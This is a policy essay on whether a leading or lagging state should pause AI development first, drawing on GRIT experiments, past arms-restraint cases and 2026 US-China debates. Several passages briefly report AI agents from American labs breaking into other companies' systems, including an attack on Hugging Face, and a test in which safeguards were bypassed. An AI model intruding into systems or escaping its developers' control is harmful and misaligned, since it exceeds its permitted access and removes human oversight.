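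Some participants saw the opponent's move before choosing, so they could exploit its cooperation without risking a surprise. They still cooperated more when the opponent used GRIT than when it continued as before, and so did participants who chose first or at the same time. The difference persisted in the last ten rounds, when the opponent no longer retaliated. A player who moves first can therefore sometimes elicit cooperation despite being exposed. But the opponent was exposed only because of the order of play, and it didn't have fewer resources than the other player.

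In that experiment, the comparison opponent cooperated half the time, so more frequent cooperation might explain part of the effect. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) provide a better test in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*. They classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors and had them play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. After ten mixed rounds, the programmed opponent used GRIT, copied the participant's previous move (tit-for-tat), or always cooperated. Both cooperators and competitors responded cooperatively only to GRIT.

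The response from competitors suggests that restraint can work even on a rival that isn't especially friendly. In Kydd's model, a hostile state always races in the final round, but it may benefit from cooperating over many rounds. A cooperative reply therefore doesn't show that the rival is benign.

States make decisions in groups, and Lindskold and Collins (1978) tested whether GRIT works on groups too. They had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play against one of four programmed strategies. GRIT produced more cooperation from both groups and individuals than the other three, which were tit-for-tat, cooperating half the time, and making deceitful announcements.

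GRIT, which included some retaliation against players who took advantage of it, did better than always cooperating. This seems to favour the leader, which could resume training from a strong position if the laggard ignored its pause. A laggard close behind could make a similar threat, but one far behind or short of chips might have little to threaten with.

An earlier experiment suggests that it is better to retaliate in proportion. In Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner's *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (1976), 60 women could threaten a programmed opponent with a ten-point penalty and impose it if the opponent didn't cooperate. The opponent took between zero and twenty points in return, then switched to honest promises of cooperation. At first, these promises worked better if the opponent had taken ten points, matching the penalty, than if it had taken five or twenty.

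Unequal power may also change how people behave before anyone makes a concession. Lawler (1992) reviewed research on bargaining and concluded that unequal power leads to more hostile tactics and fewer conciliatory ones than equal power does. This doesn't show that people ignore conciliation from a stronger or weaker party, but it suggests that neither side is especially likely to offer it, even if the leader's advantage gives it room to do so and the laggard would be easier to believe.

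#### From students to governments

Yoder and Haynes argue that student participants should be good enough for testing the direction of an effect. If policymakers are more rational and experienced, they should follow the logic of costly signals at least as closely as students do. The same reasoning makes the exact rates of cooperation less reliable, since experienced officials might cooperate more than 54% of the time. But officials can be prone to worst-case thinking, and their countries' institutions may encourage it.

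AI restraint would probably be harder to interpret than a move in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory game. They told their players the true probability of meeting a benign partner, and each player could see exactly what the other had done, which in some ways made reassurance easier. Governments have to guess at a rival's aims and may not know whether a training run has stopped. Their advisers can also disagree about who is ahead.

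Yoder and Haynes's players had two rounds and couldn't communicate, whereas governments can talk to each other, inspect facilities and spread their concessions over months. In *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, Patchen (1987) compared laboratory experiments with studies of relations between nations and found that they largely agreed. Responding in kind generally worked, provided that one side was also willing to make a unilateral gesture when both were stuck in competition.

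## Past cases in which the stronger or the weaker state moved first

Both stronger and weaker states have made the first move toward restraint. Britain was ahead of Germany at sea when Winston Churchill proposed in 1912 that both countries stop building battleships. China had only just tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 when it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States was the stronger side in 1991, when it withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons, and a leading space power in 2022, when it gave up a type of anti-satellite test. These four cases are hand-picked and differ in much more than who was ahead, so they can't establish a rule.

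### Churchill's naval holiday, 1912–14

Britain and Germany were in an expensive naval race when Churchill became the minister responsible for the Royal Navy. Between 1908 and 1912 Britain launched 29 battleships and battle cruisers and Germany launched 17, according to Maurer (2014). In March 1912 Churchill told Parliament that Britain would build two extra ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. He also offered to cancel the five ships Britain planned for 1913 if Germany took a "holiday" that year and didn't build its planned three. He made similar offers twice in 1913, proposing to drop four British ships if Germany dropped two.

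Britain gave up nothing by proposing the naval holiday, because it would stop building only if Germany did. Even if Germany had accepted, either country could have started building again after a year or two. The holiday would not have reduced Britain's advantage either, because Britain had launched about 1.7 ships for each German one and the 1912 offer would have cancelled ships in the same proportion. Churchill could fairly say that stopping together would not worsen Germany's relative position, but German leaders wanted to change that position.

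Kaiser Wilhelm II replied politely that a naval holiday was possible only between allies, but privately called Churchill's speech arrogant. In 1914 he wrote that Britain was really challenging his right to decide how much sea power Germany needed. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, thought British diplomats were trying to wreck it. He feared they might succeed, because by 1913 the German parliament was becoming less hostile to a holiday. The British ambassador reported that German leaders couldn't stop believing that Churchill had a hidden motive.

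They were partly right, because Churchill privately admitted in 1914 that he didn't expect an agreement, and a German refusal would help him defend naval spending against critics in his own party. Maurer, writing for a magazine devoted to Churchill, considers the offer sincere and blames German intransigence for its failure, but also describes this domestic motive.

Some British officials worried that the offers made Britain look weak. *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914* (Langhorne, 1971) quotes Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office in its notes. Crowe wrote that every German believed the growth of the German fleet had improved relations with Britain. He deeply distrusted Germany, so his claim is not neutral evidence. But any German official who did believe it had a reason to keep expanding the fleet.

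The offer also faced obstacles that had little to do with British strength. Langhorne's notes show that Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality, which the British government could not give. German law also fixed the size of the fleet and the date for completing it. The Taranaki Daily News (1913), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that German critics thought a holiday would cause a crisis in the shipbuilding industry.

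In February 1914, months before Britain and Germany went to war, Tirpitz publicly rejected Churchill's proposed naval holiday. By that spring, though, Tirpitz had concluded that adding more ships would be counterproductive because it would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead. Churchill's threat to outbuild Germany seems to have influenced Tirpitz more than his offer to pause building.

### China's no-first-use pledge, 1964

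On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) also proposed a world summit on abolishing the weapons.

China gave up very little at the time by promising not to use nuclear weapons first, because it had exploded only one device and had yet to turn it into a usable weapon. Three days later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told congressional leaders that the United States had 2,700 nuclear weapons on alert that could survive an attack, and that 800 would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage on the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). Using a bomb first against the United States would have been suicidal. The promise limited China more in its dealings with neighbours that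 had no nuclear weapons, which it might otherwise have threatened. But China could withdraw the promise at any time, and nobody could verify short of a war that China would keep it.

American officials had predicted much of this behaviour. In May 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau expected a nuclear-armed China to avoid rash military action because of its "relative weakness", and to pose as peaceful in order to keep support in the developing world. The prediction is among the declassified documents in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr 2014). Analysts who expected a weak China to talk peacefully whatever its aims could learn little about those aims from its peaceful statements.

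Eleven days after China's nuclear test, a committee of American officials discussed how to respond. The minutes, attached to *Next Meeting of the Committee* (Thompson, 1964), show that one official, Richard Gardner, worried less about China using its bomb first than about the bomb neutralising American deterrence. Nobody in the minutes cited China's no-first-use pledge as reassuring. A few days later another official, Harlan Cleveland, wrote that China would doubtless start using nuclear blackmail. Time magazine reported that the State Department had already called China's proposed summit "a sucker proposal" because China had not mentioned inspections.

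The United States made no matching pledge and focused on reassuring China's neighbours. It had considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites but had decided against it by the time of the test, so the pledge can't explain that decision.

The pledge has become somewhat more convincing with age. Chinese leaders have reaffirmed it without revision ever since, and no other nuclear power has such a restrictive policy (Mount, 2024). In a separate paper, Mount (2024) cites a former Chinese general, Pan Zhenqiang, who argued that China would need a much larger arsenal to abandon the pledge. For decades, China's small arsenal was therefore better evidence of its sincerity than its words were, particularly once the country was rich enough to build more. By the same reasoning, the rapid expansion since 2020 makes the pledge less convincing. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds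 that the policy has not changed, but that China has become more interested in tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield.

Alberque's more hostile interpretation, in *China and No First Use*, is that China made the pledge to deflect criticism for building a bomb after claiming that it wouldn't, and that it now promotes no first use to distract from its build-up.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991

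On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* calls this approach "unilateral-reciprocal" because Bush committed the United States to acting alone but challenged the Soviet Union to do something comparable. Osgood had recommended a similar approach, but with a small first move, whereas Bush's was large. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

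The military loss was much smaller than that figure suggests. The staff of the Joint Chiefs had found nuclear artillery shells expensive, prone to problems and largely obsolete now that conventional weapons were more accurate, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Civilian policy staff at the Pentagon opposed getting rid of them. The United States also kept its long-range missiles and submarines, which deterred a Soviet attack.

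Some of the cuts were easier to reverse than others, because weapons removed from ships could be put back but dismantled warheads could not. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, report that the Pentagon insisted on storing many of the warheads for its sea-launched cruise missiles and did not decide to retire them until 2010.

Bush sent the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, a letter before the announcement and telephoned him the same day. Gorbachev had already asked defence and foreign ministry officials for a preliminary analysis, according to the White House's *Telcon with Mikhail Gorbachev President of the USSR* (1991). Eight days later Gorbachev announced largely matching cuts. He also proposed a binding treaty on tactical weapons with inspections, which the United States was not ready to negotiate. *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary* (Chernyaev,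 1991) includes a paper that Gorbachev gave Bush in October. The paper lists further steps, including a plan to cut long-range warheads to 5,000 instead of the 6,000 set by treaty.

Gorbachev would have found it hard to dismiss the initiative as a trick, since Bush had taken up ideas that Gorbachev himself had proposed years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research organisation in Washington. The Soviet government also had urgent reasons to agree. Hardliners had attempted a coup in August, and the country was breaking up. Sokov and Potter report that a nationalist movement in Azerbaijan had tried to seize nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders needed the savings even more than American leaders did, and Gorbachev hoped that a success with Bush would help him politically. In a later publication, the Archive (2016) estimated that without the exchange, hundreds or even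 thousands of warheads would have been scattered across more than a dozen republics when the Soviet Union collapsed.

The Soviet collapse makes the case hard to interpret, because both governments wanted to secure Soviet weapons quickly, whatever they thought of each other's intentions. Gorbachev might have responded much less generously if the Soviet Union had been stable.

Later American presidents had less success with informal cuts. In 2001 George W. Bush proposed reducing both arsenals without a formal agreement. Vladimir Putin agreed to the reductions but insisted on a treaty. In 2013 Barack Obama suggested that both countries lower their warhead limits by about a third through a joint declaration. Russia refused unless the two countries also discussed missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Unlike Bush's father, neither president made deep cuts first, so the comparison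 is imperfect. Still, these cases suggest that American strength was not enough to make informal restraint work once Russia had recovered.

The 1991 cuts held up surprisingly well without inspections or agreed numbers. The two sides even disagreed about what "central storage" of warheads meant. American officials thought it ruled out sites near the ships and launchers, while Russian officials thought it only meant sites run by a particular department, some of which were on naval bases. In 2004 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound, but it apparently kept making the cuts, and in 2018 it said the initiatives remained relevant. Sokov and Potter credit the initiatives with cutting at least 25,000 tactical weapons. By their estimates, the Soviet and Russian stockpile fell from almost 22,000 to about 5,000, so the weaker side may have made around two-thirds of the reductions.

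### The American anti-satellite pledge, 2022

On 18 April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth, according to *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Kimball, 2022). Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own old satellites in such a test.

The United States had done the same in 2008, using a missile fired from a ship (Sheetz, 2022, *U.S. commits to ending anti-satellite missile testing, calls for global agreement*). The Secure World Foundation (2022), which campaigns for the sustainable use of space, said the pledge formalised a policy the country had followed implicitly since 2008. So the United States had apparently not intended to carry out the tests it gave up. It kept the missiles and could still practise without hitting a satellite. It would also benefit if other countries stopped, because debris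 from these tests can threaten satellites for decades. A later president could abandon the pledge with a single announcement, though the debris from a destructive test would be very hard to hide.

Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, saw the US pledge as a way to promote norms of responsible behaviour in space. But the White House had aims beyond reassuring its rivals. It criticised Russia and China by name for their own tests, according to Asia Times (2022), and Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests* (2022) described the pledge as partly a rebuke to Russia, which had invaded Ukraine two months earlier.

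In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine to call on all states to make the same commitment, with Russia and China among the nine. One can't tell from their votes whether they thought the United States was trying to freeze an advantage. That complaint would have been weaker than Germany's in 1912, because both countries had already destroyed satellites in tests. States that hadn't yet done so would have given up more by accepting a ban.

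### Strength, weakness and the size of the sacrifice

| Case | First mover's position | Given up without conditions | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval holiday | Stronger | Nothing | Rejected the offer |
| No first use | Much weaker | A threat it could hardly carry out | Made no matching pledge |
| Nuclear initiatives | Stronger | Thousands of weapons of declining value | Largely matched the cuts |
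| Anti-satellite tests | Stronger | Tests it was not planning | Opposed a global commitment |

Of the three moves from strength, only Bush's got a matching response, and the Soviet Union had unusual reasons to give one. Bush also committed the United States to giving up much more than Churchill or the Biden administration offered to give up unconditionally. This fits the theory of costly signals but supports it only weakly, because many of the weapons Bush gave up were obsolete.

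A stronger state's offer of restraint looks most like a trick when the proposed limit covers whatever the weaker state is using to catch up. Germany was building battleships to challenge Britain, so a halt would have preserved British superiority. The Soviet Union, by contrast, wasn't trying to catch up in nuclear artillery. China made a complaint similar to Germany's about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests above ground. A Chinese diplomat told the Americans that the treaty would consolidate their nuclear monopoly, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), and China repeated the charge in its 1964 statement.

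China would be much more likely to make that complaint if an American AI pause were conditional on a Chinese one, because a joint pause would preserve the American lead just as Churchill's naval holiday would have preserved Britain's. If the United States paused alone, Chinese officials would find it harder to argue that it was trying to preserve its lead. The naval holiday is therefore a better guide to how China might receive a proposal for a joint pause than to how it would react to a unilateral one. None of the four cases shows how a rival responds when a leader lets its lead shrink.

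China's weakness seems to have made its pledge less informative, since American officials already expected China to be cautious. But the pledge is a poor analogy for a Chinese AI pause, because China made it on the day it took its largest step towards catching up and then continued to develop its weapons. A promise not to build the bomb would have been a closer equivalent. China would have given up much more by making it, and it might have impressed American officials more.

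Politics inside the rival state also mattered. Some German ministers wanted to spend less on the navy, but in 1913 the British naval attaché in Berlin warned that repeating the offer of a naval holiday would only help the hardliners. Bush's 1991 initiative strengthened Gorbachev, who already wanted disarmament. A leader considering restraint would want to know which faction in the rival government would benefit, and that can't be inferred from which state is stronger.

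### How AI differs

A naval lead took years to disappear. Britain launched 12 more large warships than Germany between 1908 and 1912. If it had then stopped while Germany launched three a year, Germany would have needed four years to make up the difference. Churchill could have taken an unconditional one-year holiday and lost about a quarter of that lead, whereas a one-year AI pause could erase the United States' whole lead. The United States risked even less from a slow or dishonest response to its 1991 cuts, because its long-range weapons protected it throughout. It did not finish those cuts until 2003.

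Restraint was also easier to see in two of the cases than it would be with AI. Naval attachés could follow the construction of battleships, and a destructive anti-satellite test scatters debris across orbit. Secret AI training is harder to detect, like warheads kept in a disputed storage site. The 1991 initiatives survived that uncertainty, but a few months of hidden training might change which state is stronger, which a few hidden tactical weapons would not have done.

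AI resembles the 1991 case in one way that could make restraint easier. Bush and Gorbachev both feared that the Soviet government would lose control of its nuclear weapons, so each gained from the other's cuts even without much trust. The American and Chinese governments could come to share a similar fear of AI systems escaping human control. But Bush and Gorbachev were mostly giving up weapons that their armed forces could do without, while the American and Chinese governments don't see their best AI models as expendable.

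## The case for American restraint from strength, and the case against

Several American analysts argue that the United States should act first on AI safety because it leads, but few want it to stop training models unilaterally. Senator Bernie Sanders came closest in early September 2026 by calling for an immediate pause on AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Most of the others propose first moves that would give up little of the lead, such as disclosing accidents, publishing safety research or regulating American labs. The Trump administration has mostly responded to the proposal for a full pause, which is easier to argue against than these smaller steps.

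### Room to slow down

The Center for American Progress argues that work on controlling AI needs time more than it needs chips, energy or money. The leading state can spare some time. If the United States is five to nine months ahead, as estimated earlier, it could pause for three months and still lead, even if China continued at full speed.

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society doubts that the American lead is worth much. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that the benchmark leader changes every week or two. By Graylin's figures, the United States spends over a trillion dollars a year on AI to stay 2% or 3% ahead of China, which spends $50 billion to $80 billion. Benchmark percentages are a poor measure of a lead, but the spending gap is large enough to raise the question of what the extra money buys.

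American officials clearly disagree with Graylin. At an event hosted by the news site Breitbart on 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China were to pull away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews. If officials agreed with Graylin, a pause would reveal little about their intentions, because they would be giving up something they didn't value. A government that shares Bessent's view would be making a large sacrifice by pausing, which makes its pause unusually convincing but also unusually unlikely.

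### Whether China would follow

American restraint would achieve more if China's pace depended on America's. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, starts from the observation that Chinese labs tend to match the best American systems some months later. If they do so partly by copying, as an earlier section discussed, slowing frontier development in America would eventually slow Chinese labs too.

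The usual objection to American restraint is that China would carry on regardless. Graylin calls this one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries, because China already regulates the technology more heavily than the United States or even Europe. China's internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release. Other rules cover deepfakes, addictive content and chatbots that pose as romantic partners, and Chinese labs are liable for harm their models cause.

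These rules are good evidence that Beijing is willing to impose costs on its AI companies, but none of them limits how fast a lab may train a stronger model. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, adds that China's regulations did not dramatically slow innovation. That should reassure Americans who fear that any regulation would lose them the race. But because the regulations didn't slow China much, they don't show that it would accept a slowdown.

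### The danger from American labs

The leader's models are the most likely to do something nobody has seen before. The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably fears an American lab rushing out an uncontrollable model under investor pressure more than it fears Chinese labs, which it believes it controls. If American labs create most of the danger, the United States can remove much of it on its own.

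Some people inside those labs consider the danger extreme. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to ChinaTechNews. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate has a reason to want American labs to slow down, whether or not doing so impresses China.

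But a long American pause might let less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says that as of 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites an American government test in which testers used a common trick to get round safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

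Those tests measure how easily people can misuse a model, which is a different problem from a model escaping its developer's control. The less careful labs would also have to catch up before they could take the lead, so the objection is much weaker against a three-month pause than against a two-year one. In the meantime, the United States could help make Chinese models safer. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on alignment and control, and thinks it could be worthwhile for the United States to publish even if China didn't. Chinese companies might build the methods into open-weight models that people use around the world.

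Some safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them would reduce the leader's advantage. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

### Persuading Beijing by example

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the United States could greatly influence China by honestly showing what it observes and how it is responding. The Center for American Progress quotes her view that the July attack on Hugging Face is by far the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The think tank proposed opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and letting Chinese officials ask questions.

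A briefing would barely shorten the American lead, and Chinese engineers could judge the technical details for themselves. But a government that wanted to frighten its rival into slowing down would also have reason to publicise alarming accidents. Toner also advises the United States to visibly restrain its own labs, which would make the evidence more persuasive to Chinese officials.

The administration has been doing some of this. The Center for American Progress argues that the licensing system for American frontier models shows a willingness to act and could give diplomats an opening. But the rules are unpublished, which limits the effect because Beijing can't tell what would make Washington take a model off the market again.

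Brundage and Werner also want to reassure China that the United States does not mean to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. If Chinese leaders thought American AI threatened their hold on power, they might cut corners on safety, merge their AI companies' efforts into one national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. Among other measures, Brundage and Werner suggest that Washington pay to fix security flaws in open-source software on a large scale, because that would protect every country. This would be useful but a weak signal of good intentions, since even a hostile American government would want to fix flaws in software that American companies use.

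### Safety in parallel

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes a way for a country to act first without needing its rival to believe it. Under "AI safety in parallel", each country takes the precautions its own security requires, whatever the other does, and a binding agreement would be welcome but not necessary.

Sheehan still wants the two governments to talk. They could compare ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. American officials couldn't take a Chinese promise on trust, but over many conversations they could probably tell whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk. Without such contact, each side will tend to assume the other is racing recklessly.

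Sheehan opposes loosening American chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Making AI safe takes sustained effort, and a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly. If Chinese officials were interested only in that trade, Sheehan would want American officials to walk away.

The approach suits precautions that a country would want even if its rival took none. Testing models for dangerous abilities easily qualifies because it requires little sacrifice. A national slowdown is harder to justify this way because the leader has to give up part of its lead. Sheehan acknowledges that parallel measures might not be enough as the technology advances.

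### The administration's case

The best-known objection to unilateral restraint is Bessent's statement on 8 September that the United States can't pause because China won't. Bessent sees the stakes as so high that they leave little room for experiment. In June he called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won.

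President Trump took a similar line after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in an essay on 12 September. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). The next day Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

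Kyle Chan of Brookings and Anthropic, in its paper, both worry that China could be first to make the next leap in hacking ability like that of Claude Mythos Preview. An American pause would make that more likely, in exchange for safety benefits that nobody can measure in advance.

The objection is stronger if the lead is short. In April, Bessent put the lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. The table shows what a three-month pause would have to achieve for leads of different lengths. It uses the payoffs and forecasting error from the earlier sections, and assumes that China does not slow down and that the risk of catastrophe without a pause is 20%.

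| Lead, in months | Chance of finishing first without a pause | Chance after a three-month pause | The pause must cut the risk from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 50% | 5% |
| 6 | 93% | 77% | 13% |
| 9 | 99% | 93% | 18% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 99% | 19.6% |

At three months, the bottom of Bessent's range, the pause would have to remove almost three-quarters of the risk to be worthwhile, which is a lot to expect from so little research time. At nine months, it would have to remove only about a tenth. Most estimates published since April suggest a longer lead than Bessent's, but not long enough to settle whether the pause would be worthwhile.

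The answer also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If it were three times as bad as winning is good, a leader just three months ahead would need the pause to cut the risk only to about 14%, instead of 5%. People who think AI could kill everyone would use a much higher ratio.

Trump's objection is more fundamental than Bessent's, because a Chinese promise to slow down might satisfy Bessent but would not persuade someone who thinks there is little to fear. If the risk of catastrophe were 1%, a leader six months ahead would lose by pausing even if the pause removed the risk entirely.

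The best reply to Trump is that the people giving the warnings have inside knowledge of the systems. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. A chief executive might gain from rules that burden competitors, but self-interest is a less convincing explanation for the warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He left the industry in September, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026).

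### One company or one country

Another common objection is that whoever slows down will be overtaken. Anthropic made this point about a single lab in its June report, and Axios described a consensus among industry leaders that no lab can risk slowing down alone. This is a good argument about companies, but it doesn't apply to the United States as a whole.

Suppose one American company is seven months ahead of China and a second is five months ahead. If the first stops for three months and everyone else carries on, it will be four months ahead of China and one month behind its American competitor. The national lead falls from seven months to five, and it stays at five however long the first company stops. If the government stops both companies for three months, the national lead falls to four months, and a longer pause would shrink it further.

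A company that pauses alone can lose its position without doing much harm to the United States or much good for safety, because its competitor soon reaches the same level of danger. Bessent's warning about China is therefore a weak argument against such a pause. A national pause does slow frontier AI development in the United States, but Anthropic's point about changing the front-runner applies only if the pause lasts long enough for China to catch up.

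One company's slowdown might still lead others to slow down. According to *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the labs establish shared safety standards. If the other American labs followed, the result would resemble a national slowdown without a government order. But each lab would be relying on the goodwill of competitors who want the same customers. The government could remove that worry by requiring all of them to slow down at once.

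Graylin proposes to deal with the domestic race by pooling the labs' work in an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Companies would compete to build products on the shared AI model. Pooling would end the duplication Graylin complains about, but it is far more ambitious than a pause and would take much longer to arrange.

### Widening the lead first

Anthropic's *2028* paper takes a position between racing and slowing down. It appeared on 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, as ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) noted. Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by blocking two ways Chinese labs keep up: gaining access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and distilling American models.

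The paper describes two futures. In the first, Washington closes both channels, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and democracies have time to set the rules for advanced AI. In the second, Washington leaves them open and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Companies in both countries then feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the American lead is large.

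The table above supports part of this argument, that a longer lead would make restraint much less risky. A leader 12 months ahead could pause for three months at almost no risk. Many race models also find that a comfortable lead lets the leader take more safety precautions. The disagreement is mainly about whether the United States can build such a lead in time, and whether it would then give up any of it for safety.

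#### Whether the controls would work

Graylin doubts that chip controls can hold China back for long, as do Brundage and Werner. Graylin was working in China when the restrictions arrived and says friends in the chip industry immediately got calls from officials offering money and customers. Chinese data centres later had to buy some of their chips from domestic suppliers. Brundage and Werner accept that the controls slow China down but think it will still have very powerful AI eventually.

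Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls and remains far behind. It cites a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. So far, the shortages that Chinese labs reported in November fit Anthropic's account better. And a delay may be enough for the strategy to work, if the United States uses the time to make AI safer.

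#### Whether the lead would arrive in time

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and tighter controls halve China's pace. If American labs continue at full speed, the lead takes ten months to reach 12 months and almost three years to reach 24 months. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and in its favourable scenario American companies have what it calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" by then. The longer lead might therefore arrive at the same time as the systems it was meant to help make safe.

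The paper also sets no point at which the United States should stop extending its lead and start using it. Its three recommendations are to tighten chip controls, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI, all of which would benefit Anthropic commercially. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a response in the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as beyond question.

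Washington and the American labs have since followed the first part of the plan, with the November chip rule and stronger defences against distillation. But Trump resists guardrails to preserve American leadership, and a president could make that argument whether the lead was seven months or 24.

In September, Amodei proposed slowing down and tightening controls together. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. This combination deals with the problem of timing, because if the controls halved China's pace, the United States could also drop to half speed and keep its seven-month lead indefinitely. Amodei has since questioned whether an agreement between the major powers on a temporary halt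 could last, and favours a mix of regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*.

### What the controls do to trust

Restraint is supposed to show that the United States doesn't intend to exploit its advantage, but chip controls can easily suggest the opposite. After Amodei's essay, the state-backed Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

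Tightening the controls can weaken the reassurance a later pause provides without eliminating it. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 30% chance that the United States is benign. They think 60% of benign governments and 90% of hostile ones would tighten the controls, so seeing the United States do so lowers their estimate to 22%. If it then pauses, as 80% of benign governments and 20% of hostile ones would, their estimate rises to 53%. Without the controls, the same pause would have raised it to 63%.

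A larger problem is that a short pause from a long lead is weak evidence of good intentions. If the controls had made the United States so secure that 60% of hostile American governments would also be willing to pause for a few months, a pause would raise China's belief that American intentions are good only from 22% to 28%. A longer pause would be more convincing, but if China continued at full speed, a leader 24 months ahead would have to stop for 20 months to take the same risk as a leader seven months ahead who stopped for three.

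Supporters of widening the lead can answer that a country far enough ahead doesn't need its rival's trust. If the United States were 12 months ahead and China were progressing at half speed, American labs could stop for two years before China caught up, whatever Chinese officials thought of the motive. That would be enough if making AI safe took an extra year of work, but if it took ten, no plausible lead would be long enough and the United States would need China's cooperation. The choice between widening the lead and building trust therefore depends heavily on how long safety research would take, which nobody knows.

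The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI on the day the new chip rule took effect, so controls have not ruled out all cooperation. But neither country gave up any ground in the race by reaching that understanding. A promise to slow down would be a much bigger sacrifice, and China would have to make it while the United States was deliberately limiting China's ability to catch up.

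#### The danger of a closing window

A wider lead might also affect the risk of war. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch responded to the 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause for six months. They argued that if a pause let China briefly catch up, Xi might see a fleeting opportunity to act against Taiwan. They wanted the United States to extend its lead as a deterrent, unless fears about AI safety became overwhelming.

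One of their own examples suggests the opposite. They mention that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected their dependence on America to keep growing. A China that expected chip controls to leave it further behind every year would be in a similar position, and Brundage and Werner worry about that kind of reaction. A lead could plausibly be dangerous both when it shrinks temporarily and when it seems certain to grow.

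### Talking from strength while refusing to slow down

On the day Anthropic released its paper, Bessent told CNBC that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" about AI with China "because we are in the lead", according to *China Economy* (2026). He doubted that the same discussions would be happening if China were as far ahead. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that he also considered keeping the lead "of utmost importance".

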